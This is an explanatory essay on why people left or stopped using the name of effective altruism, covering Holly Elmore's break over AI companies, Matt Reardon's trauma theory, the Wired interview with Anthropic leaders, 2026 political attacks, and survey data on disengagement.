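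Elmore still called herself an effective altruist in February 2024, when she led a protest outside OpenAI. In the press release she had written "charter" where she meant "usage policy", which implied that OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The company had actually changed the rules for using its products and was working with the Pentagon. Horrified, she corrected every copy she could find and told the protesters. Mikhail Samin, who had attended, thought the corrected version was misleading too. He wrote that it could make people think OpenAI was building weapons, when the company was working on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. He wanted the EA community to find a way to stop individuals from doing this sort of thing on their own. Elmore refused to accept the community's authority, saying "Just because I am an EA doesn't sign my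 organization up for EA norms".

Samin had a point about the message, whether or not one agrees with his remedy. But Elmore was only applying the separation of discussion from campaigning that she had proposed in 2022. She had since become a campaigner and learned that people who value exact wording can find fault with almost any leaflet.

In June 2025, Elmore wrote that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem". She said she could see fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing the AI companies or losing the "legitimacy" of being associated with them. She believed many of these people cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world. She was hurt because she had thought effective altruists shared her moral burden, and she compared herself to a spurned lover.

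Some people who knew the industry agreed with her. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had struggled with courage himself, especially while he worked at OpenAI, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the companies when doing so improves safety, found that policy professionals were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. Both accounts were firsthand, so the charge of timidity rests on more than one disappointed campaigner's impression. Chris Leong agreed that many people lacked courage, but doubted that shouting at them would help unless someone first showed them a realistic way to be bold.

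David Denkenberger thought she was blaming everyone for the faults of a few. He guessed that most effective altruists opposed a pause, at least for now, but also disliked the companies' race to build more powerful systems. A commenter on another of her posts quoted a survey of Forum users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately and 21% would support one after a particular event or threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. In total, 39% favoured stopping at once and 60% favoured stopping at some point, so Denkenberger probably underestimated support for a pause.

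Although this hardly looks like a community in love with the AI industry, Elmore was complaining about the influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington who worked for Anthropic, sat on its board or turned down her grant applications. Members in other countries can say they support a pause without making one any more likely.

### Can anyone change an institution from inside?

In another Forum post, Elmore announced that she was giving up on EA. She had been telling people at AI companies that they were deluded to think they could change those companies from within, and realised she had been trying to do the same with EA. She wrote that she would no longer go to parties where she had to be nice to people from the companies, and that no one who worked for one could be her friend, though they could always contact her for help in leaving.

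She had some first-hand evidence for this view, writing that at Rethink Priorities her wish to please Open Philanthropy had affected how clearly she could think. An AI company could presumably have a stronger effect than a distant funder on someone who depended on it for a salary and shares. She thought safety researchers who joined the companies soon adopted their outlook and then helped one another rationalise it.

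Her years inside the movement had won her some support, however. One reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts. She would probably have lost that donor if she had written the movement off in 2023. Another reader pointed out that PauseAI US had done well in the Forum's annual donation election, though it narrowly missed winning any money. But she had not won over the people who controlled the largest grants. She drew this distinction herself, writing that younger and less involved members liked the idea of a pause but the core community did not.

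She also accused Open Philanthropy of lying to her and of turning her down because it wanted Anthropic to win. She knew that it had turned her down, but she could not observe its motive. As a commenter noted, a funder may reject an organisation because it strongly opposes the work or because the application fell just short. Her suspicion has some basis, since Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, as Bouchard points out in *The sad decline of effective altruism*. Such ties give a funder good reason to explain its decisions carefully, but they do not show that this decision was corrupt.

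Some readers objected that Elmore was not describing them. She answered that anyone who had to keep distinguishing themselves from other effective altruists should ask whether the name suited them, and reminded them that they could leave. In her view, a small core wrote the teaching materials, controlled the money and decided what was fashionable, and everyone who used the name supported that core. She had spent years insisting on her own version of EA and now felt she had been "co-signing the bad stuff".

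A PauseAI supporter who had changed careers because of EA disagreed. They had gone to its conferences, lived for months in a hotel for effective altruists and agreed with the philosophy, and EA money had paid for their work at PauseAI. They knew of no other large community with so many kind and knowledgeable people, and argued that critics who withdrew would only give the leaders more power. This is again Hirschman's choice between exit and voice. The supporter had gained a job by staying, while Elmore had spent years trying to persuade the leaders, who refused.

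Around the end of 2025, another commenter suggested that the quarrel was more ordinary than Elmore made it sound. Reasonable people could disagree about how likely a catastrophe was, how much useful safety work anyone could do inside the companies, and whether a movement for a pause would succeed. Elmore disagreed. She replied that effective altruists counted any small improvement in technical safety as a success but would count her as a failure unless she won a full international pause. She said they had also stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as evidence against protesting.

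If people do judge the two kinds of work that way, she is right to object, because a campaign that fails to win a pause might still make weaker regulation easier to pass. The commenter accepted this and asked what partial successes PauseAI US had achieved so far, and at what cost. That is the right question, and technical researchers should have to answer it too.

Her manner also had drawbacks. She accused one critic of threatening to stop caring about AI because she had made him uncomfortable. A man who had worked with him replied that the critic had made real sacrifices to work on AI risk and had helped make the case for grassroots lobbying of Congress. Someone else thought her anger was useful because it attracted disillusioned people on the edges of EA who were tired of its politeness. She could plausibly have both alienated allies and attracted new ones, but nobody in the discussion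 had figures for either effect.

### The opposite choice, and criticism from outside

Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November, why he was going to work for the kind of company Elmore was telling people to leave. He had joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and led the team that investigated its main assumptions about AI. At Anthropic he would help design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore called him a sellout and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope".

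Carlsmith and Elmore agree that AI could be catastrophic, and each left a job in the EA world to do something about it. They disagree about whether employees who worry about AI risk make an AI company safer or only make it look safer, and neither of their careers can settle the question.

A year later, in the AI Frontiers magazine essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) took a position close to Elmore's. Williams argued that effective altruists had grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and called on humanists to take the lead. The essay appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The next day, in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complained that the share sale had made some effective altruists on the company's staff enormously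 rich.

Williams is not known to have ever been an effective altruist, and Shultz writes about the movement as an outsider, so their essays are criticism of EA, not accounts of leaving it. Elmore had already predicted that the movement, if it survived at all, would split into friends and opponents of the AI industry.

### What the field lost

Bouchard and Elmore both left because they disagreed with EA about AI, but their objections have little in common. If Open Philanthropy moved half its AI budget to bednets, Bouchard would presumably be delighted, while Elmore would still ask why it wouldn't back a pause. Elmore would be delighted if it moved the same money from researchers on good terms with the AI companies to protesters outside the companies' offices, but Bouchard would think it wasted.

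Bouchard and *Why I'm leaving* both objected to AI safety work, but as far as anyone can tell, neither writer had ever done it. Their leaving could mean fewer future donors and recruits, but it removed no one from the field. Elmore was still an effective altruist when she took up AI safety advocacy, and she left the community to continue it. A tally of effective altruists would count her as a loss, but by the end of 2025 she was running an organisation with a staff of three and a yearly budget of about $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million in 2026.

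Whether that helps AI safety depends partly on who is right about the companies. Elmore believes technical research will achieve little until governments halt the development of more powerful systems, and she urges safety researchers to quit the companies. If she is right, each resignation she brings about is a success, though someone who thinks the best safety research happens inside those companies would consider it harmful.

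## Dropping the name while keeping the work

Elmore left effective altruism publicly, but others in AI safety have dropped the name without announcing it. They still do the work the movement recruited them for, but when asked whether they are effective altruists, they change the subject or say they are "EA-adjacent". In one community survey, 31% of respondents had stopped saying "EA".

Most of the evidence about these people is what they say in public, which may not be what they believe. Someone who accepts the whole philosophy may keep quiet about it to get a job in Washington, and someone who stopped believing in it years ago may not have updated their website.

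"EA-adjacent" is also a vague phrase. One person in their forties discovered the movement through the FTX scandal, read its books, took its introductory course and now gives 5% of their income to effective charities. They call themselves adjacent because they seriously doubt utilitarianism and don't intend to change careers, which is roughly what the phrase should mean. *My lament to EA* uses the phrase to mean leaving the community while staying in the same field. But some people who go to the conferences and agree with nearly everything they hear there also use it, which puzzled Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours.

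### Reardon's theory of trauma

In a 2025 essay, Reardon wrote that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 now said they were adjacent to the movement, or gave an even vaguer answer. He would have understood this if they had left AI safety for unrelated work, but he wrote that they were still working on the same problems for the same reasons, and had not changed their minds about the core ideas or most of the people.

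He didn't think they owed the movement lifelong loyalty. He was content for them to leave the Forum and talk about AI safety without mentioning EA, which might even attract people with other values. He objected to their evasive answers when someone asked about EA directly. People who ask usually know something about the person's past already, so evasion rarely fools them and makes an innocent connection look suspicious. He suggested better answers, such as that they had been involved for several years, still had a lot of sympathy for the ideas, and saw their present work as separate.

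The simplest explanation is that EA's reputation had fallen and people wanted to distance themselves from it. Reardon accepted this but wondered why such clever people were doing it so badly. He speculated that they had been students when a loose connection to a racist or sexist could ruin someone socially. They might also have taken bland advice from communications consultants, or privately redefined "effective altruist" to mean only a fanatical utilitarian, but he thought the main reason was trauma.

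Reardon imagined an early member who had watched a student philosophy club grow into a global movement with, by his figures, more than $40 billion to give away. In two or three days the movement lost over half the money, and the world came to see its most famous supporter as a criminal. EA was the centre of this person's life, so they assumed outsiders were thinking about it too and blaming them. Reardon compared them to a parent who has lost a child in a car accident that was nobody's fault and who senses pity or blame in everyone they meet. When respected members began to distance themselves from EA, others copied them and thought of strategic reasons afterwards.

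Reardon labelled the essay "incomplete speculation" and said he had posted it on the Forum at the request of its staff. The label is fair because he was guessing at the feelings of people he had not interviewed. Trauma should make someone awkward about EA even among old friends, where they risk nothing by using the name, while someone protecting a career would be guarded with a journalist but relaxed with friends. One commenter mentioned people who were active in EA but called themselves adjacent "in polite company", which sounds more like protecting a career.

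He also thought most outsiders barely knew EA existed, and in another discussion guessed that perhaps 20% of people in tech had heard of it. Others thought the figure was higher among people working on AI in Silicon Valley, many of whom blamed EA for the attempt to remove Sam Altman. Those are the outsiders who matter to an AI researcher in San Francisco, so some of the fear was probably realistic.

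### Rival explanations

One commenter on the essay had stopped using the name before that was common. They had been involved since 2012, but were alarmed by the political views they found around a blogger popular in the movement, and raised their worries with CEA's community health team and several prominent members. The replies were so weak that the commenter felt betrayed. Someone else objected that the commenter had the facts about the blogger wrong. The commenter answered that people who feel betrayed will pull away whether or not they are right. That is true, but the movement's leaders would need to know whether the complaint was accurate before deciding what to do.

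This person complains about EA to effective altruists, but becomes more likely to admit their connection to it when an outsider mocks it. A careerist guarding their reputation would do the opposite.

The same commenter suggested that people might avoid the name because outsiders misunderstand it. A liberal Episcopalian who says "I'm a Christian" to someone who has heard of no Christians except Mormons is telling the truth but giving the wrong idea. A newcomer who arrived well after FTX said at their first meetup that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist. They expected people to picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech, when they wanted to convey a way of choosing charities. People with this worry should be happy to explain themselves when they have time, and they would probably accept a narrower label if one existed. Someone with something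 to hide would stay vague even with time to explain.

Others may want to look impartial. If a known Yankees fan predicts that the team will win the World Series, listeners discount the prediction. A policy researcher who warns about AI might also be more persuasive without a movement's name attached. But a researcher who wants to look impartial should refuse flattering labels too, and should have refused the effective altruism label in the summer of 2022, when it could bring opportunities.

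Another commenter pointed out that more effective altruists were close to power than in 2018, and that people in politics have tactical reasons not to say what they think. Someone replied that this was not a separate explanation, because if EA had an excellent reputation, ambitious people would be eager to use the name. That seems right, since ambition can explain why a bad reputation matters more to some people than others, but not why the reputation is bad. If ambition is the main motive, we would expect people to start using the name again once they leave sensitive jobs.

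For staff at AI companies, disagreement about AI may matter more than any scandal. Effective altruists are still arguing about whether it is safe to try to build artificial general intelligence, and someone who has joined Anthropic has already taken a side. If this disagreement drives people away, we would expect them to speak well of EA's work on malaria but not of its opinions about AI. We would also expect people on the other side of the argument to drop the name, as Elmore did.

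Some people who seem to have dropped the name may never have used it. One commenter said that many people in Britain who worked in EA fields, the commenter included, would not have called themselves effective altruists even before 2020. They saw effective altruism as a question about how to do good, and thought it made little sense to turn a question into an identity. If so, Reardon may have been noticing people who would always have rejected the name but had not been asked before. This explanation is the easiest to check, because an old biography or conference talk would often show whether someone had used the name.

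Reardon thought "I don't do labels" was a feeble answer, since nobody gives it when asked about Nazism, and people can always say how far a label fits. Another commenter replied that many people who detest fascism would hesitate to call themselves antifascists, because the word suggests they belong to certain activist groups. This is a good reply, but it only excuses people from using the label, and they could still describe their connection with the movement.

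Several of these reasons can be true of the same person, who may not know which matters most. One member listed their own possible motives: they saw the typical effective altruist as more hardcore than they were, they worried about future jobs, they wanted the person in front of them to like them, and part of their mind always tracked status. They suspected that they might be telling themselves the choice was strategic, made for the sake of AI safety, when their main motive was to avoid effective altruism's low status.

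Ruth, the invented engineer, removed the words "effective altruist" from her website in the spring of 2023. An archived copy from 2021 would show that she had no long-standing objection to the label. If she talked freely with her choir about her years in EA but avoided the subject when applying for a government job, career worries would be the most likely reason. If she also avoided it with the choir, and even with her old housemates, Reardon's theory would be more plausible.

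### The *Wired* interview

The best-known case comes from a March 2025 *Wired* article about Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps develop the constitution for the company's Claude models, said she had met effective altruists there but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

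A critic on the Forum compared these remarks with the two women's histories. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. Askell was once married to William MacAskill and was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amodei's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd. Another commenter found a 2017 wedding website on which Amodei and Karnofsky described themselves as excited about effective altruism.

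The critic had no objection to the Amodeis not identifying with EA, but thought it was dishonest to suggest that their ties to it were weak. The critic also trusted them less as a result, reasoning that if the leaders of an AI company would be evasive about something anyone could look up, they might be evasive about more important things that outsiders can't check.

One defender answered that the critic had confused belonging to a community with wanting to do good. The pledges were more than ten years old, and people change. Another early signatory had since said that the movement became too stupid for him. Others thought that Amodei only meant she didn't want to talk about EA, or that the journalist had picked the worst lines from a longer conversation. *Wired* did not print the questions, so this is possible.

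Nobody can show that Amodei identifies with the term, and she may never have done so. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither she nor her brother has identified as an effective altruist. If so, they did not drop the name, although the wedding website shows that she once liked the idea. Whether the term is outdated is a matter of opinion. Of her remarks, "I'm not the expert" is the hardest to defend. Almost anybody could say it truthfully, but from someone who had known the movement so closely, it gives the impression that she knew little about it.

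Askell's remark was about the company, not herself. She may have understated how many of her colleagues were effective altruists, but she was not hiding her own past, since her personal website still prominently displayed her pledge at the time of the dispute.

An Anthropic employee commented in the discussion that they identified as an effective altruist, as did many of their colleagues. They said they got enormous value from the community, and considered Anthropic far closer to EA in spirit than almost any other large company, though much less so than an EA organisation. They thought the quotations were misleading and would not have said those things themselves. But they had some sympathy for the speakers, because a journalist can make anybody look bad by picking out their most damning public statements. The comment shows that people can work at Anthropic without giving up the name. But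 the employee was writing under a user name to a friendly audience, and had far less to lose than the company's president.

Some readers thought it was unfair to quote from a wedding website. Others answered that the views of people who build such powerful technology are a matter of public interest. One commenter who had tried to hire for leadership jobs in EA said that a fair number of candidates had turned them down because they did not want people criticising their personal lives on the Forum. Criticism from the movement's own members can therefore deter people from associating closely with EA, even without a scandal or a hostile reporter.

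*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. The movement has no formal membership, so this is easy to say truthfully, and it leaves open how many of the movement's ideas he still agrees with.

### Neel Nanda keeps the name

In April 2025, while effective altruists were still arguing about the *Wired* article, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, wrote on the Forum that he still identified as "an effective altruist, not EA adjacent" (Nanda, 2025, *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*). He said he was extremely against stealing billions of dollars, and thought FTX was a good reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons. But he didn't see what FTX had to do with whether people should look for the most effective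 ways to do good and then act on them. He also said he respected many people in the community.

Nick Laing, another member, thanked him and hoped a few more high-status people would do the same. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the movement's turn to AI had put her off, not FTX.

Nanda can easily keep the name because he defines effective altruism by its philosophy, and fraud can't disprove a philosophy. Bouchard judged the movement by what it had become. Reardon thought the public defined it even more simply, as the people who go to EA conferences and write on the EA Forum. By that standard, a safety researcher who gave up both in 2023 can honestly say they are not an effective altruist, even if they agree with all of Nanda's statement. They would mislead people only if they implied they had never been one.

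Researchers who keep the name also help those who can't escape it. Suppose that 100 respected AI researchers have a past in EA and 95 of them never mention it. A journalist looking for examples of effective altruists will find only the other five, alongside Sam Bankman-Fried. Each of the 95 has protected their own reputation a little, but together they have made the movement look worse, which gives the remaining five a reason to go quiet too. Reardon called this a free-rider problem. It is a reason for people with secure jobs to speak up, but speaking up would be a lot to ask of a junior researcher whose next employer may dislike EA.

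### New costs in 2026

Reardon returned to the subject in 2026 and was more hopeful. He believed that great people were increasingly willing to call themselves effective altruists, and he predicted that the movement would openly and proudly use its name within a few years. He gave no figures, and he was recruiting for his own project to revive local EA groups, which gave him an incentive to be optimistic.

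He also blamed FTX less than before. He now thought its collapse had sped up two older trends. Effective altruists had been becoming more professional, and more of them had been concluding that AI mattered most. An AI safety group hiring an accountant doesn't have to persuade candidates to care about farmed animals or take a giving pledge. It can tell them that AI might be dangerous and that the pay is decent. People hired this way would have had little use for the name even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

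Conversely, one commenter who worked on something other than AI said that their values had not changed, but that being part of the community no longer helped them act on those values.

The name became a much greater political liability that September, when the Trump administration turned on EA after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that groups linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult".

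In a memo that Curi and Caputo obtained, one of Trump's political advisers claimed that EA put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried but complained mostly about things like veganism, rights for digital minds and warnings of AI doom. Nolan and Forlini suggest that opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it could lead to new laws. If so, the attacks would have come even if FTX had never existed.

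The memo also named both Amodeis among the people behind the movement, despite their statements distancing themselves from it. Disowning the name evidently gives people that famous limited protection, since an opponent can look up who they married or what they signed. It may work better for a junior analyst whose only link is having attended a conference years ago.

The name can put off people on both sides, for opposite reasons. Connor Williams thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to stop them, while the administration complains that they want to slow the companies down. A safety researcher at one of those companies could therefore want to drop the name when talking to either a Pentagon official or a protester.

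The attacks could also help test Reardon's original theory. If people who kept the name throughout the FTX scandal removed it from their biographies in autumn 2026, and those in Washington did so more often than those in London, political caution would explain the pattern much better than trauma from 2022.

Some prominent people responded by defending the movement openly. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) wrote that he had helped to launch it, and cited *The Economist*'s finding that most people familiar with its principles support it. That may not reassure someone who lacks Singer's fame and is looking for a job in government, since people who know the principles are probably friendlier to the movement than average, and the person reading the application may have seen only the headlines.

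Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that people were curious about EA and that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at its October conference in New York. But people can attend without calling themselves effective altruists. One attendee, Shanil Wijesinghe, described EA as "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", which is much how the commenter from Britain remembered people describing it before 2020.

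Olvera, who defended EA publicly that October, wrote that much of the movement was keeping quiet. She added that many people in AI safety would rather not be called "AI safety" either. They work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls, and may prefer to name that specific problem. She also wrote that many had joined the field because they were worried about AI, not because of EA. So a safety researcher who doesn't use the words "effective altruist" in 2026 may never have been part of EA.

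## What surveys show about who disengaged and why

In a Rethink Priorities survey run from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, about a year after FTX collapsed, 31% of respondents had stopped saying "EA". *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports the results. The survey asked people whether they had pulled back from the community and what they disliked about it, so the answers offer a rough test of whether the people who wrote exit accounts were typical.

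Only 398 people answered the survey, compared with 3,567 for the full EA Survey of 2022. Rethink Priorities emailed earlier respondents who had agreed to take follow-up surveys and posted a notice on the EA Forum. The notice, *announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*, also advertised a separate survey about harassment, which might have attracted readers with a grievance. People who came from the Forum and other links were less satisfied than those who came from the email and mentioned diversity and FTX more often.

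### How many people pulled back

Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged with EA, 31% had not changed and 29% had become more engaged. The balance was probably better before the scandals. In a comment on West's *Retention in EA* (2021), David Moss noted that about 18% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had lost interest over the previous year, less than half of the 39% above. The two measures are not equivalent, because people can stay interested in EA but have less time for it.

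Most of those who pulled back seem to have made only modest changes. Of the respondents, 31% had stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its projects and ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time. More drastic changes were much rarer: 6.8% had stopped using EA's online spaces, 6.3% had permanently stopped promoting its ideas, 5.5% had stopped going to events, 4.3% had stopped working on any EA projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. In a sample of 398, the last two figures represent about 17 and 10 people, so a handful of different answers would have changed them noticeably.

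The 4.3% is also hard to interpret. Ruth, the invented engineer, kept her job, but by 2023 she might have stopped thinking of it as an EA project. She could then have truthfully said that she no longer worked on EA projects, and so could someone who had quit AI safety to open a café.

In reply to a reader's questions, Moss examined which changes tended to occur together. People who had made one of the drastic changes were more likely to have made others, and most of these changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the middle of the scale. But satisfied people also dropped the name, and those who dropped it were, if anything, slightly less likely to have made the drastic changes. For most of them, dropping the name was apparently not a first step towards leaving, so counting the 31% as departures would greatly exaggerate how many people left.

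### Are the writers' reasons typical?

The survey invited everyone, satisfied or not, to give reasons for being dissatisfied with the community and to say how important each one was. It did not ask people why they had pulled back. A total of 304 people gave reasons, which the researchers sorted into themes. One answer could fall under several.

Of those 304 people, 22% gave EA's choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% its leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, 18% scandals, and 16% too much focus on AI, existential risk and longtermism. Most of the answers about AI also counted towards the 22%. The other complaints about causes came mainly from people who wanted more attention paid to animals or global health.

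By this measure, many people who stayed in EA shared the complaints of those who wrote about leaving. Ryan Carey and Elizabeth Van Nostrand distrusted the leadership, kta and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan felt excluded, and Yarrow Bouchard thought EA focused too much on AI. If the researchers had counted reasons of any importance, diversity and inclusion would have come first, at 38%, although that theme included a few people who thought EA worried about diversity too much.

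The researchers had a theme for people who wanted less attention to AI, but none for people who, like Elmore, wanted effective altruists to stand up to the AI companies. Perhaps hardly anyone raised that complaint, or the researchers may have filed it under leadership.

Of the people who gave any reason, 13%, or roughly 40, said FTX was a very important one. The figure was 4% for the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, 3% for scandals involving harassment, 1% for Nonlinear and less than 1% for Wytham Abbey. Moss and colleagues warned that recent events were probably fresher in people's minds. That makes FTX's lead over OpenAI more striking, because the OpenAI crisis was only a few weeks old and FTX had collapsed more than a year before.

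An anonymous Forum member who follows the movement's statistics asked why complaints about diversity and the choice of causes, which people had been making for years, would leave them less satisfied now than in late 2022. Moss suggested that much of the community had assumed the main organisations knew what they were doing, and that FTX had damaged this faith and made people more receptive to other criticisms. If that is right, the 13% figure understates the harm FTX did. A member who had put up with the focus on AI out of respect for the leaders might have lost that respect in 2022 and, a year later, sincerely named AI as the problem.

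Moss also checked whether people who had changed their behaviour had different grievances from everyone else. They complained more about nearly everything, and no single complaint stood out. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that one particular reason drives people away, though a sample this small could easily miss such a reason.

Women and non-binary respondents mentioned diversity, the choice of causes and the focus on AI as reasons for disengaging more often than men did, while men more often mentioned scandals, leadership and faults in how the community reasons. The most engaged respondents mentioned leadership and scandals most often. Similarly, in the exit accounts, the long-standing insiders wrote mostly about leaders, while the women who wrote in November 2022 focused mostly on how men had treated them.

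Burnout was not among the survey's main themes, but the 2022 EA Survey had asked about mental health. Sleegers and Moss (2023) reported in *EA Survey 2022* that 37% of respondents said EA had improved their mental health and 16% said EA had worsened it, including 2.8% who said it was greatly worse. More engaged respondents were more likely to report a change in either direction. kta's experience was therefore a minority one, but if the figures held for all of the roughly ten thousand effective altruists, about 280 would say that EA had greatly worsened their mental health.

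Some of the survey's respondents had also rated their satisfaction in late 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, so the researchers could compare those ratings with what the same people remembered a year later. The original ratings averaged 7.4 out of 10, and the remembered ones averaged 6.9. Respondents may have been recalling a slightly later period, when more of the story had come out and the mood was worse, or what they learned afterwards may have changed how they remembered late 2022. People who write about why they left long after the events face the same difficulty.

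### The people who did not answer

All these percentages describe people who were still willing to answer a survey about effective altruism. Someone who has left may not read the Forum and may delete the email. The full survey has the same problem. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who identified with effective altruism or was at all engaged with it, so a person who had left entirely could reasonably think it wasn't meant for them. In the comments, a local group organiser asked when the survey would close, so as to plan how to get members to fill it in, but this would tend to reach people who still come to meetings.

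Suppose that 20 of 100 effective altruists have left. If all 80 who stayed answer a survey, and those who left are a tenth as likely to answer, the researchers receive 82 replies, two of them from people who left. People who left then make up about 2.4% of respondents, although they are 20% of the original group. Real response rates are far below 100%, but the result would be the same as long as those who left were still a tenth as likely to answer as those who stayed.

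The same calculation can be run backwards to estimate the true share of people who left. Suppose, generously, that the 4.3% who had stopped all EA projects had left. The true share is then 4.3% if people who left were as likely to answer the survey as anyone else, about 8% if they were half as likely, and about 31% if they were a tenth as likely. Nobody has measured their response rate, so the survey alone cannot rule out any of these figures.

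When a survey misses people who left, it also distorts the reasons it reports. If all 20 people who left did so because they distrusted the leaders, and 16 of the 80 who stayed had the same complaint, the true share would be 36 out of 100. A survey that reached everyone who stayed but only 2 of those who left would find 18 out of 82, or 22%, which is close to the share of actual respondents who blamed the leadership.

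Moss and colleagues acknowledged this problem but noted that the error could run the other way, because unhappy people may be especially keen to say so in a survey. The anonymous Forum member doubted it. Between late 2022 and late 2023, more respondents had rated their satisfaction at 3, 4 or 5, and fewer had rated it at 9 or 10. The lowest ratings should have become more common too, but about as many people as before chose 2, and almost nobody chose 1. The commenter concluded that the least satisfied people had stopped answering. Moss called this a neat idea but correctly noted that few people had ever chosen the lowest ratings, and he thought the argument carried little weight as a result. Still, the commenter's broader point, that people who have left are more likely to ignore a survey than to seek it out, seems more plausible than the opposite.

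### The survey of leavers

Moss and Carey debated whether many good people were leaving in September 2023, under *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*. Carey anticipated the objection that his friends were not representative, but said the silence of people who had already left distorted the picture more.

Respondents' satisfaction in the December 2022 survey had fallen by about half a point out of ten, which Moss took as evidence of a fairly limited loss of morale. He accepted that the true fall could be larger if the unhappiest had dropped out, and said it would be useful to know whether many people were leaving. But he thought the movement had recently grown faster than one would expect if many were dropping out.

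Carey replied that half a point was a lot on a scale where most people choose something near 7, and estimated it at about 0.4 standard deviations. Using the 2022 EA Survey's standard deviation of about 1.7 points, half a point is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is still more than the raw figure suggests. He also pointed to other answers in the same survey. More than 55% of respondents had some concerns about the organisations that run the community, 31% had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders, and about 39% were less likely to associate with EA. Only 25% had concerns about EA's philosophy. He noted that these respondents were the people enthusiastic enough to fill in a survey after the disaster.

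Moss and Carey both had a point, partly because they were discussing different things. Moss had good evidence that most members were still fairly content. Carey was worried about a smaller group of experienced people, a few dozen of whom could leave without noticeably changing the average of more than a thousand answers. He estimated that perhaps a quarter of the people who knew EA as well as he did were about as pessimistic as he was. Another member, who claimed to know EA equally well, could not think of anyone who had left, so consulting friends could not settle the matter.

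Moss's argument from growth has weaker support. Growth depends on how many people join as well as how many leave, and Carey had already warned that new recruits might not know about the movement's failings. By March 2024 the anonymous Forum member was also listing signs of decline, including fewer donors to EA Funds (a group of the movement's grantmaking funds), fewer new giving pledges, and flat Forum traffic. These signs appeared during a boom in public interest in AI, which should have helped the movement.

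Moss proposed two ways to find out more. One was to ask current members how many people they knew who had left. The 2019 EA Survey had asked something similar, and 27% of respondents knew somebody who had been engaged in EA and no longer was. Among those who knew more than ten effective altruists well enough to ask a favour, 72% did. Answers like these show how visible departures are but not how many there have been, because a hundred people may all be thinking of the same well-known member.

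The other proposal was what he called a "non-EA Survey", for people who had dropped out or had looked at the movement and declined to join. Rethink Priorities would have reached them mostly through referrals from people they knew. It had discussed the idea with researchers and community builders at another organisation, but lacked the staff and money to carry it out, and does not seem to have done so since. The following March, Moss said he had also been unable to get funding for further work on how fast the community was growing.

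A survey by referral would mostly have reached people who still had friends in EA. Ruth's former housemates could have forwarded her the link, but the survey would still have missed anyone who had let every friendship lapse. Even so, it would have been much better than asking only those who stayed.

### Leaving before the scandals

People left effective altruism before 2022 too, so the accounts of people leaving mean little without some idea of the normal rate. For 80,000 Hours, Todd (2020) collected the available estimates in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*. "Value drift" was the community's term for members gradually ceasing to act on its values. Todd preferred to measure "drop out", and counted people only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considered high-impact, so Ruth would not count as having dropped out.

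| Group | Period | Share who dropped out or cut back | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 people giving about 10% of their income, or the equivalent | 5 years | 64% | 18% |
| People who took the 2014 EA Survey | 4 years | 40% | 12% |
| 16 people giving about 50% of their income, or the equivalent | 5 years | 44% | 11% |
| Members of Giving What We Can | 5 years | 23% | 5% |
| 69 people at a CEA weekend retreat in 2014 | 6 years | 14% | 2.5% |
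| 24 speakers at the same retreat | 6 years | 4% | 0.7% |

The yearly rates assume that the same share left every year, though Todd thought people were more likely to leave early on. The estimates vary widely partly because the groups were so different. The retreat's speakers were already closely tied to the movement, and 20 of the 24 worked at EA organisations six years later. The two groups of donors were acquaintances of Joey Savoie, who made the first estimate of this kind. Most of his 50% donors who "dropped out" still gave around 10%, and only about two of the 16 seem to have stopped giving altogether.

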